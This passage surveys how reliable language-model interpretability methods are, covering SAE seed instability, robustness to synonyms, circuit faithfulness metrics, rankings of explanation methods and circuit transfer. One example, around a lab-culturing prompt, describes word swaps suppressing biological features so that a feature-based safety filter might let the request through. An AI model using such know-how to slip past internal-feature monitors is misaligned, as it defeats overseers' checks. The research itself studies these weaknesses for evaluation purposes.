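Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the SAEs' initial weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If this means that 30% of each SAE's features have a counterpart in the other, the Jaccard overlap is about 0.18. They also found that features differed across seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs.

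Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially. Broad clusters of related features may be more consistent than the individual features in them. This pattern is reassuring for someone who wants a general picture of a layer, but much less so for a safety team looking for signs of a rare behaviour.

The ring of months suggests that two SAE runs could learn different features and still find the same structure. Each run might cover the ring with a dozen directions at slightly different points, and both might reconstruct the months well. A feature-by-feature comparison would then record many mismatches. Some of the unmatched 70% may be of this kind, though the overall figure cannot show how many.

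Theory also gives a reason to expect disagreement. Suppose activations are sums of a few features from a true dictionary. Barez and colleagues explain that classical theory guarantees that this dictionary can be recovered, apart from the order and scale of its features, when the features' directions differ enough. When directions are similar, several combinations of features can produce the same activation, as in the example of (1, 1). According to the survey, such similarity is probably unavoidable in large language models.

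Seed differences also weaken comparisons between SAE designs. If two designs differ by less than two runs of the same design do, the comparison cannot show which is better. Barez and colleagues say that few published comparisons have rigorously accounted for this.

### SAEs trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to Pythia models of many sizes, with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, these SAEs got label and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs applied to trained models.

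A transformer with random weights has learnt nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. An SAE may therefore find a feature that is active on the word "bank", and a labelling model may describe it correctly, even though the label describes the input text rather than anything the model learnt to do with it. This is probably why the scores are so high.

This shows that a high average score is not enough evidence that an SAE has recovered a learned computation. The features of trained models may still be meaningful, because two sets of features can have the same average score and very different contents. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with randomised ones and measuring how abstract the features are. For example, a feature for any kind of financial risk would be better evidence of learning than one for a single word. Zafar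 and colleagues made a similar comparison with untrained classifiers when they tested word scores.

### What a synonym can change

Ladner and Althoff tested whether features survive rewording in five models from different families. They took sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and chose a target word with many dictionary senses in each. They then changed only the words before the target, since later words cannot affect a model's activation at that position. There were three levels of change:

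- **One synonym:** a synonym replaces a single content word.
- **All synonyms:** synonyms replace every content word before the target.
- **Full rephrasing:** a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the target word.

The table shows the Jaccard overlap between the top 20 features before and after the change, averaged over the layers of each model.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rephrasing |
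|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

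An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.13 means that about five do. In Gemma 2 2B's SAE, swapping in one synonym leaves 17 or 18 features, and a full rephrasing leaves 14. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasise come from GPT-2's SAE at its least stable layer, the worst case in the study. The transcoder was much more stable than the SAE in GPT-2 but much less stable in Gemma 2 2B.

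These figures come from a search for the worst case, not from averaging over actual rewordings. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations of all its variants and used the lowest and highest value of each coordinate to define a box. A program then searched the box for the point that changed the top 20 features most. Many points in the box correspond to no real sentence, because they can combine coordinates from different variants, and an activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates. Real rewordings therefore probably change fewer features than the table suggests. However, the search could have missed the worst point in the box, which may change more features than the table shows.

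The study's main example has the same limitation. It uses the prompt "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online". At the word "culture", four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B had biological labels, including one about mould. The permitted changes were single synonyms, such as "somebody" for "someone". The search found a point in the resulting box where all four biological features dropped out of the top eight, so a safety filter that relied on them might have let the request through. But the search was designed to suppress those four features, and the result applies to the point it found, not to the sentence with "somebody".

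Features may also change because the model's behaviour has changed, an ambiguity that also affects word scores. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this, and report that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be minor, for instance if "the" narrowly overtakes "a", but synonyms clearly do affect the model's output.

Their second measurement avoids much of this problem by comparing the replacement with the model at the same point. The gap at a point is the largest difference, on any coordinate, between a transcoder's output and the MLP's, or between an activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. If the model changes and the replacement follows it, the gap stays small. Searching for large gaps gives a lower bound on the worst case. A verifier, a program that tracks ranges of values through a network, proves an upper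 bound for every point in the box.

In GPT-2, both the largest gap the search found and the limit the verifier proved grew in later layers, so the increase is not just a result of the verifier overestimating the gap. GPT-2's sensitivity to synonyms cannot by itself explain the increase either. Ladner and Althoff think the later layers of these replacements may be too inaccurate to interpret.

### Training an SAE to be verifiable

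Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for GPT-2's sixth layer with an objective that also penalises the range of possible gaps. The proven limit on the gap fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features per input fell from 74.4 to 13.9.

However, retraining made reconstruction slightly worse on unaltered text. In another test, it worsened the SAE's median limit from 11.0 to 30.4 when each coordinate could vary by only 0.01, but improved the limit when coordinates could vary by 0.05 or more. Retraining therefore seems to trade some accuracy near the original text for better behaviour further away.

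The retraining did much less to keep the same features at the top. Ladner and Althoff could prove that two or three of the top 20 would remain there throughout the box, but not that any others would. The top-20 measure also fits this SAE poorly, because a list of 20 must include inactive features when fewer than 14 are active.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself. This is reasonable, since the retrained SAE follows GPT-2 more closely, but the 21% flip rate does not measure how many of the feature changes were justified. Each proof also covers only one layer. For the sixth layer, the boxes would have to be about five times larger before the proofs could be linked into a guarantee for the whole model.

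### Circuit scores and how components are switched off

To test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers switch off the rest of the model. They can do this by setting activations to zero, replacing them with an average, adding noise, or using activations from a prompt that does not produce the behaviour. They may also intervene on whole components or only on the connections between them.

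*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, seemingly reasonable changes to methods for measuring circuit faithfulness often lead to significantly different scores. Its case studies include the indirect object identification circuit, one of the best-known circuits. GPT-2 uses it to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

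Suppose, for example, that GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John" by 4 points, and that contributions simply add up. The circuit contributes 2 points. A component outside it adds 1.5 points for "Mary" on every prompt, and the rest of the model adds 0.5 on this prompt but nothing on average. If a researcher sets everything outside the circuit to zero, 2 of the 4 points remain and the circuit scores 0.5. If she replaces everything outside the circuit with its average value instead, the constant 1.5 points remain too, and the circuit scores 3.5/4, or 0.88. With zeros she is testing whether the circuit can produce the preference alone, and with averages whether it accounts for what is specific to this prompt.

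Scores also depend on which components a researcher includes. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies circuits made of SAE features, using temporarily ambiguous sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. One circuit in Pythia-70m scored 3.48, and one in Gemma scored 0.07. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour. When the researchers lowered the threshold for including a feature, the scores tended to move towards 1, but slowly, and they sometimes moved away from it.

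Searching for circuits automatically requires researchers to make more choices. According to Barez and colleagues, ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one at a time and keeps those the behaviour needs, can return different circuits depending on the order of removal and the threshold. Benchmarks can fix these choices so that methods are ranked fairly, but this does not show that the chosen test is the right one.

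### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when the test is fixed, more than one circuit may pass it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the general question of whether mechanistic interpretability is identifiable, meaning that the evidence can single out one explanation.

Redundancy is the simplest obstacle. Suppose a model has two pairs of attention heads, and either pair can continue a repeated sequence when a researcher removes the other. Each pair is then sufficient but not necessary. Two teams that each stop at the first sufficient circuit they find could publish different explanations with equally good scores. Barez and colleagues say that many behaviours depend on redundant pathways, which often makes strict necessity and sufficiency hard to achieve.

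Researchers can also agree on the circuit but disagree about what it computes. For example, a model might answer yes when exactly one of two clues appears in a text. Unit A is active when at least one clue is present, unit B is active only when both are, and the model answers yes when A is active and B is not. Two interpretations fit every activation. One is that the model checks for "at least one, but not both". The other is that it counts the clues, since the number of active units always equals the number of clues, and answers yes when the count is one.

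Both readings predict the same answers about these two clues. The choice between them matters if someone concludes that the model can count, because that suggests it would also handle three or four clues. Evidence from two clues cannot support that conclusion.

### What researchers can do with unstable features

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not as a complete list of what the model truly uses. If a feature leads a developer to prompts that the model handles badly, she can confirm the problem by running them, whichever seed produced the feature.

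The reply is much weaker when a team fails to find a feature. If most of an SAE's features have no counterpart in the next run, the absence of a deception feature from one dictionary is poor evidence that the model does not represent deception, because another run might have found one. Training several SAEs would help, though it would take more compute. But a team that kept only the features found in every run would tend to discard the rare ones, some of which may be real.

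Another reply is that instability may be fixable because it depends on the SAE's design. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the standard penalty on the sizes of entries were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even when both were equally sparse. However, that penalty causes shrinkage, which TopK avoids. Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative represents a feature such as the months with a group of directions rather than one. It reduced absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but its reconstruction was worse in matched comparisons on GPT-2. Improvements are clearly possible, but so far they have tended to worsen other properties that researchers want.

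Researchers can also make narrower claims. A team could report that certain heads preserved 88% of the preference for "Mary" on a stated set of prompts when the team replaced everything else with averages, rather than claim to have found "the circuit for indirect objects". A second sufficient circuit would not refute the narrower claim, nor would a lower score obtained by using zeros instead of averages. However, the claim covers only the computation the team examined, and an auditor usually needs to know what the model will do with untested prompts.

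## Whether an explanation method works equally well across tasks and languages

Several studies have tested whether the ranking of explanation methods stays much the same when the task changes, and often it doesn't. This matters to a developer who has to explain a new classifier, because she will usually pick a method that did well in someone else's comparison, which probably used a different model and kind of text. That comparison helps her only if its ranking also holds for her task.

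### How researchers rank methods

The most common way to rank explanation methods extends the deletion test. Researchers replace the 10% of words that a method scores highest with a mask token, then the top 20%, and so on until no words remain. The faster the model's performance falls, the higher the method ranks. Using every step avoids arbitrarily choosing how many words to delete.

Another way to rank explanation methods is by how highly they place the words that people marked as the reason for the correct label. If people marked two words and a method ranks them first and fourth, its precision is 1/1 at the first marked word and 2/4 at the second, so its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the two can favour different methods.

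A planted shortcut is the closest thing to a known correct explanation. In a test that Lyu and colleagues describe, for example, grammatical articles determine the labels of film reviews.

### Rankings of word scores

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared nine versions of word-scoring methods on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and judging the sentiment of tweets. They applied the methods to three kinds of model, including BERT and the LSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word. A method's overall score is the average of five measures, including the deletion test, agreement with marked words, how well the explanation reveals the model's confidence, and whether similar computations receive similar explanations.

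| Method | BERT, sentence pairs | BERT, film reviews | BERT, tweets | LSTM, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.583 |
| Gradient × input (length) | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 | 0.685 |
| Gradient × input (mean) | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 | 0.481 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 | 0.233 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 | 0.605 |
| Removal | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 | 0.589 |
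| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 | 0.343 |

LIME ranked first of the nine methods when BERT compared sentences, but last, below random scores, when the LSTM classified film reviews. This may be partly because the LSTM was poor at classifying the reviews, with an F1 score of 0.567. The test set also had only 199 reviews. They averaged about 835 tokens, so the copies LIME made by deleting random words covered a much smaller share of the possible deletions than they did for a tweet.

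Gradient methods ranked first or second in all nine combinations of task and model. But a user has to choose one method from this family, and the most successful version, gradient × input with the length, ranked first in four of the nine.

"Length" and "mean" are two ways to turn the gradient for a word, which is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the word's vector, into a single score. If the entries are 3 and −3, they cancel and their mean is 0, while the length of the list as a vector is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2. On sentence pairs, this choice alone moved gradient × input from 0.796 to 0.364, a larger difference than the one between most rival methods.

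The ranking also changed with the measure. Gradient methods did best on the deletion test, while LIME, Shapley values and removal best revealed the model's confidence, as expected, since those three compute their scores from changes in the model's output. The two tests use different definitions of importance, as do removal and Shapley values, which gave different results for "not bad".

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided some of this ambiguity by planting the answer. They added new tokens to copies of real texts and let one of three rules set the label:

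- **Single token:** one planted token decides the label.
- **Token in context:** the token decides the label only if a second planted token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the order of two planted tokens decides the label.

The altered copies enlarged each training set by 20%. The researchers then required a model trained on the mixture to score close to 100% on test texts whose labels followed the rule, and a model trained on the original data to score about 50% on the same texts. Together, these results show that the first model used the planted tokens and that nothing else in the texts would have helped it predict the labels.

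If there are k planted tokens, a method's precision is the share of them that appear in the top k places of its ranking. The table gives averages over the study's three datasets, which were short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | BERT | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
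| Gradient (length) | LSTM | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input (sum) | BERT | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × input (sum) | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | BERT | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The ranking of the two gradient methods reverses when the model changes. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. LIME was never far ahead, but its lowest precision on any single dataset was 0.59, compared with 0.37 for the gradient's length and 0.29 for gradient × input. Someone who does not know which kind of model they will have to explain might reasonably prefer LIME, though Atanasova and colleagues' result for the LSTM is a reason not to rely on this.

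A perfect score on the easiest rule did not reliably predict good scores on the others. On full film reviews, gradient × input found the LSTM's single-token shortcut every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the rule needed a second token. For a two-token rule, a precision near 0.5 often means that the method found one token and missed the other. When tokens in the toxicity comments were ranked by the length of the LSTM's gradient, a reader would have had to go about 26 tokens down the list, on average, to find both. The reader would probably stop earlier and conclude that a single token was responsible.

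The results also depended on the method's settings. For BERT and the single-token rule on full film reviews, Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens. A comparison that used only one baseline could have ranked the method near the top or the bottom, depending on which baseline it used.

The two studies do agree that gradient × input did badly on BERT when it used the sum or the mean, which rank words identically because they differ only by a constant factor. However, Bastings and colleagues took every result from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences in the table might not hold with another random seed.

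Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, similarly found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, using a different test and more data. They compared four methods across eight datasets and two kinds of model (LSTMs with attention, and RoBERTa). For each method, they masked the tokens it scored as important, retrained the model, recomputed the scores on the remaining tokens, and repeated this. If a method is faithful, masking the tokens it selects should reduce the model's performance more than random masking does. Recomputing the scores accounts for redundant words, which may become important only after others are masked. A follow-up, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), keeps the repeated masking but drops the retraining, and checks at each step that the masked text still resembles the training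 data.

All these rankings come from classifiers that are small by current standards. The 2026 Workday study included text-generating models with up to 70 billion parameters, but it used only removal scores, so it produced no ranking of methods.

### Rankings of methods that look inside models

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested seven ways of finding a direction in a model's activations that controls a grammatical choice. The benchmark has 29 tasks, all in English. In one of them, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The researchers run the model on the first text but replace one part of its activation, the part along the direction a, with the corresponding part from the second text:

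h̃ = h₁ + (h₂·a − h₁·a) a

If a really carries the number of the subject, the model should now prefer "are". The effect is

log [ p(is)/p(are) before × p(are)/p(is) after ]

Suppose the swap changes the probability of "is" from 0.8 to 0.2 and the probability of "are" from 0.1 to 0.6. The effect is log((0.8/0.1) × (0.6/0.2)), or about 3.2. An effect of zero would mean that the swap did not change the ratio of the two probabilities.

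One of the methods, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns its direction by directly maximising the probability of the swapped answer. This gives it an unusual advantage, since it might force an output that the model has no mechanism for. To control for this, Arora and colleagues also tested every method on a meaningless version of each task, in which the "right" continuations were the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the arbitrary one. The table shows averages over all 29 tasks for the largest and smallest of the nine Pythia models in the main results.

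| Method | Effect, 6.9 billion parameters | Selectivity, 6.9 billion | Selectivity, 14 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 | 1.84 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 | 1.38 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 | 1.24 |
| k-means clustering | 1.87 | 1.54 | 0.55 |
| Principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

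DAS had by far the largest raw effect, but on the largest model it ranked third for selectivity, behind an ordinary probe and the difference in means, which requires only two averages and a subtraction. DAS still led on selectivity in the three smallest models, so a researcher who tested only those would have recommended a different method. DAS also found an effect in an untrained model, which supports the suspicion that it can create the behaviour it is meant to locate. Using labelled examples does not guarantee success either, since linear discriminant analysis uses them and barely beat a random direction.

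*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, supported earlier findings about the value of attribution methods but cast doubt on SAEs as a way to isolate variables that researchers already know to matter. Simple baselines steered better than SAEs on *AxBench* (2025), which uses a language model to write example answers that include a given concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, cite Smith and others, who found that SAEs also did worse than linear probes.

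Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since reported, in *Steering LLMs?*, that SAEs can come close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, if a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. This suggests that the dictionary already contained the useful directions and that the earlier procedure picked the wrong ones or labelled them badly. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that this is only a partial rebuttal. A developer who already has labelled examples of a concept could use them to train a probe or compute a difference in means instead.

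### From a single label to a long answer

Most of the word-score comparisons depend on having a single number to explain, such as the probability of "positive". A chatbot's answer has no such number because it is a long series of predictions, one for each token, and each token also depends on the answer's earlier tokens.

Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, note that attributions for generated text form a matrix, with a score for the effect of each earlier token on each output token. A 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer produce 60,000 scores for the prompt, plus 44,850 for the effects of earlier answer tokens on later ones. Interpreto makes the matrix readable by letting the user click on one output token at a time. In the library's example, the selected token is "models" in "for HF language models",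 and the most influential token is "language". That is probably correct, but it explains a common phrase rather than anything the sentence claims.

An obvious alternative is to add the tokens up, because the log-probability of a whole answer is a single number:

log p(answer) = Σ log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

A researcher can delete a word from the prompt and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. But that probability depends on the answer's wording as well as its content. Suppose a model answers "We declined the loan because your income is too low", but would have written "Your earnings are too low for this loan" if one word were missing from the prompt. The probability of the original answer might drop sharply when that word is deleted, making the word look important, although the verdict and the reason are the same. Comparing meanings instead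 of probabilities would avoid this, but it requires another model to judge whether two answers mean the same, and that model can make mistakes.

The Workday researchers avoided the difficulty by having their models choose among fixed label words, which turns generation back into classification. This works for a risk flag but not for a summary or medical advice. Attribution software is also less complete for generated text. Of the five libraries that Poché and colleagues compare, SHAP and Inseq can explain generated text but include no faithfulness metrics, and Ferret has metrics but handles only classification.

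Many users have turned to explanations in words instead. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, had a language model classify about 2,000 papers on interpreting language-processing models. Nearly half of the papers from outside the field of language processing used natural-language explanations. These suit long answers much better than a matrix does, but nobody can run a planted-token test on them in the same way.

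### English and other languages

Feldhus and Kopf surveyed methods in which one language model writes descriptions of another model's neurons, features or attention heads. They report that the vast majority of this work used English models and texts, and they call transfer to other languages a largely open question. Even in English, the study by Bills and others that began this line of work found descriptions scoring at least 0.8 out of 1 for only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. The score measures how well a description predicts when the neuron is active.

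Descriptions of model internals may carry over from one language to another. Feldhus and Kopf cite work by Dumas and others that found language-independent concept representations. If a feature for legal clauses is active on both English and Arabic contracts, a description written from English passages may hold for both. But the description may also be incomplete, because English passages cannot show what else the feature responds to in Arabic.

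Word scores face a more basic problem, since languages differ in what a written word contains. Lamsiyah and Mitkov (2026), in *Why Current XAI Is Not Enough for Arabic NLP*, explain why the usual highlighted words can mislead in Arabic:

- **Clitics:** Arabic attaches conjunctions, prepositions and pronouns to neighbouring words. Egyptian Arabic can write "I don't like it" as one word, so a highlight on that word does not show whether the model noticed the negation.
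- **Missing vowel marks:** Writers usually leave out the diacritics that mark short vowels. The letters k-t-b can mean "he wrote" or "books", and a score for the written form does not show which reading the model used.
- **Dialect and register:** A model may react to a regional expression or a religious phrase because of who tends to write it, not because of what it means. The highlight looks the same in both cases.
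- **Variable spelling:** The same word can appear in several forms, and developers often standardise them before the model sees the text. The words in the explanation may then differ from the ones the person wrote.

English has milder versions of these problems ("don't" also contains a negation), but in Arabic they affect a large share of ordinary words. Scoring smaller units would help with clitics, but a model's tokeniser may not split words into their grammatical parts.

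Most of the Arabic studies in Lamsiyah and Mitkov's survey explain classifiers, especially for sentiment and hate speech, and use LIME, SHAP, attention or similar scores. Many support their explanations only with the model's accuracy and a few selected examples. Few studies cover translation, summarisation or dialogue. The survey was not intended to be exhaustive, so these gaps may be somewhat smaller than they appear.

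Their argument rests on how Arabic works, and neither survey reports a measurement of whether a method such as LIME is less faithful in Arabic than in English. Researchers could make that comparison with a small change to the planted-shortcut test. They could translate a set of reviews, plant an equivalent cue in each language, train the same multilingual model on both, and compare precision. In Arabic they could also plant the cue as a clitic, to test whether a method finds evidence inside a word. Lamsiyah and Mitkov propose a related test, which is to change spelling, vowel marks or dialect while keeping the meaning, then check whether the explanation stays the same.

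### Whether a method has to be universal

Uneven performance across tasks and languages would not matter much if users knew where each method works, because they could use it only there. Bastings and colleagues limit their advice in this way. They recommend the gradient's length over more complex methods for BERT, when the question is whether a simple combination of tokens could decide the label. Arora and colleagues likewise warn that their results cover only English, one family of models and one-dimensional directions, and might differ elsewhere.

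It is unclear how common such statements are. Lamsiyah and Mitkov ask authors to report "known validity limits" but do not count how many already do, and the audit of 617 papers did not cover this. How people choose methods suggests that stated limits would often go unread. Calderon and Reichart found that users who do not develop language models favour SHAP and LIME, probably because the software is easy to use. Convenience also guided many of the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed.

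A stated range is also less useful when it depends on what the user is trying to find out. A developer may know that her model is BERT and that her texts are long, but not whether the model relies on one word, a pair of words or something more abstract. In the LSTM experiments, the reliability of gradient × input depended on which of these the model used. She can reduce the uncertainty by planting several kinds of shortcut in her own data, training a copy of her model on each version, and keeping the method that finds the most shortcuts. She learns far more from this than from a published ranking, although it tests the method on the copies rather than on her original model.

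## Whether findings about one model or set of prompts hold for others

Even when a method suits the task, its results can hold only for the prompts and model studied. Researchers who find a circuit, probe or steering vector usually want to use it on new prompts, and they often want to draw conclusions about models they have not examined. Both kinds of transfer sometimes fail, and a circuit can fail to transfer after only a small change to the prompt.

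### How researchers find a circuit for a task

In the indirect-object task, for example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers write several hundred such sentences and pair each with an altered copy in which a random name replaces the second "John", so the copy no longer shows who should receive the drink. For every connection between two components, they estimate how much the model's preference for "Mary" would change if the connection carried its activation from the altered copy. They average these estimates over all the sentences and keep the connections with the largest averages, such as the top 5%.

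Averaging makes sense only if the model processes all the sentences in much the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption on GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each circuit with

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where m is the preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. The value m_full comes from the whole model, and m_empty from a run in which every component uses its activations from the altered copy. If the preference is 4 points in the whole model, 1 in the empty run and 3.4 with the circuit, the score is 2.4/3, or 0.8.

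They began by deliberately mixing two tasks that Llama handles differently, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them, and the task is to name what is in one of the boxes. Each circuit in the table has the same number of connections.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
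| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, although each single-task circuit is nearly useless for the other task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, and 55% only in the one for entity binding. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues estimated the effects of connections with a cruder method, two of nine task pairs did not show this pattern.

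### Transfer between versions of one task

Rai and colleagues then wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. For example, an indirect-object prompt might mention three people instead of two, or use single letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on versions that differed in only one of these respects, which gave 136 pairs across the three models.

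| Task | Circuits transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%) transferred in both directions, although 172 of the 272 individual transfers (63%) succeeded. Entity binding supplies 101 of the pairs, nearly all of which compare lists of different lengths or questions about different positions in a list. In the other three tasks together, 15 of 35 pairs transferred both ways. The 32% therefore depends heavily on which versions the researchers chose, and it is not an estimate of how often circuits transfer in general.

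It also depends on what counts as a failure. A circuit from version i fails on version j if

f(circuit j on version j) − f(circuit i on version j) > noise floor

where f is faithfulness. To set the floor, Rai and colleagues resampled the 200 test prompts many times and measured how much an unchanged circuit's score varied. The typical floor is about 0.06.

This criterion compares a circuit with the one found on the prompts being tested, not with a fixed standard. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the eighth item in a list scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, which counts as a failure because the fourth item's own circuit scored 0.98. The circuit for lists of eight items counts as a success on lists of two because it scored 1.98 and the circuit for two-item lists scored 1.11, even though a score of 1.98 means it nearly doubled the effect it was supposed to reproduce.

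The noise floor does not include variation from the sample of prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits from two separate halves of the same version's prompts had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58, though having fewer prompts in each half probably lowers this figure somewhat. The median overlap between versions was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction. The circuits of pairs that transferred in at least one direction therefore differ little more than circuits from two samples of the same version's prompts.

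Some failures to transfer were large and consistent. When names were replaced with single letters, circuits failed to transfer in either direction in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit found with names scored 0.56 on prompts with letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found with letters. On prompts with names, the circuit found with letters scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the circuit found with names. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth item, compared with 0.93 for the circuit for the eighth item.

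### One task or several

Averaging over prompts may explain why a circuit found on one set of prompts fails on another. If a model uses one mechanism for some prompts and a second for the rest, averaging merges the two, and the merged circuit will work badly on prompts with a different mix. Researchers could then solve the problem by sorting the prompts before averaging. Alternatively, "addition" and "indirect object identification" may be human categories that do not match how the model's computation is organised. In that case, better sorting would produce more accurate circuits, but no single circuit would exist for the whole task.

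Rai and colleagues sorted prompts into groups by which connections mattered for each one, without using information about which version a prompt came from, and found a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, the groups largely matched the two versions. In four of the seven, different circuits clearly covered different versions, whereas random grouping produced any such split in only two. For the other 129 pairs, sorting was not consistently better than random grouping. Sorting therefore seems to detect large differences in mechanism but not subtle ones.

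*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt separately instead of averaging across prompts. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards. Whenever an attention head attends strongly to a token, the method searches for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would push that attention below a threshold. The traces for indirect-object prompts formed well-defined clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depended on whether "Mary" or "John" came first, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes of wording.

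Averaging over prompts cannot have created these clusters, so they support the view that the models do not process the task in a single way. Rai and colleagues' scores support the same view for GPT-2. The circuit found with "Mary and John" scored 0.52 on prompts with "John and Mary", compared with 0.85 for the local circuit. However, Franco and colleagues' circuits explain why heads attend where they do, which is not quite the same as explaining the model's answer.

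In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided the addition of two numbers into 64 subtasks by how many digits, from one to eight, each number had. For each subtask, Sun measured how much disabling each of Gemma 2 2B's 79,000 connections changed the model's performance, and ranked the connections by this effect. Sun then calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of subtasks.

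The subtasks fell into about five families when those with a correlation of at least 0.6 were counted as similar. One family contained sums with a longer first number, and another contained sums with a longer second number. This distinction would be unnecessary for a model that had learnt that a + b equals b + a. Gemma's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20%.

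The count of five families depends partly on the similarity threshold. At 0.4, all the subtasks belong to one family, and as the threshold approaches 1, each subtask becomes its own family. Both groupings are accurate, because the subtasks share important components but use them differently. Whether Gemma has "an addition circuit" therefore depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same.

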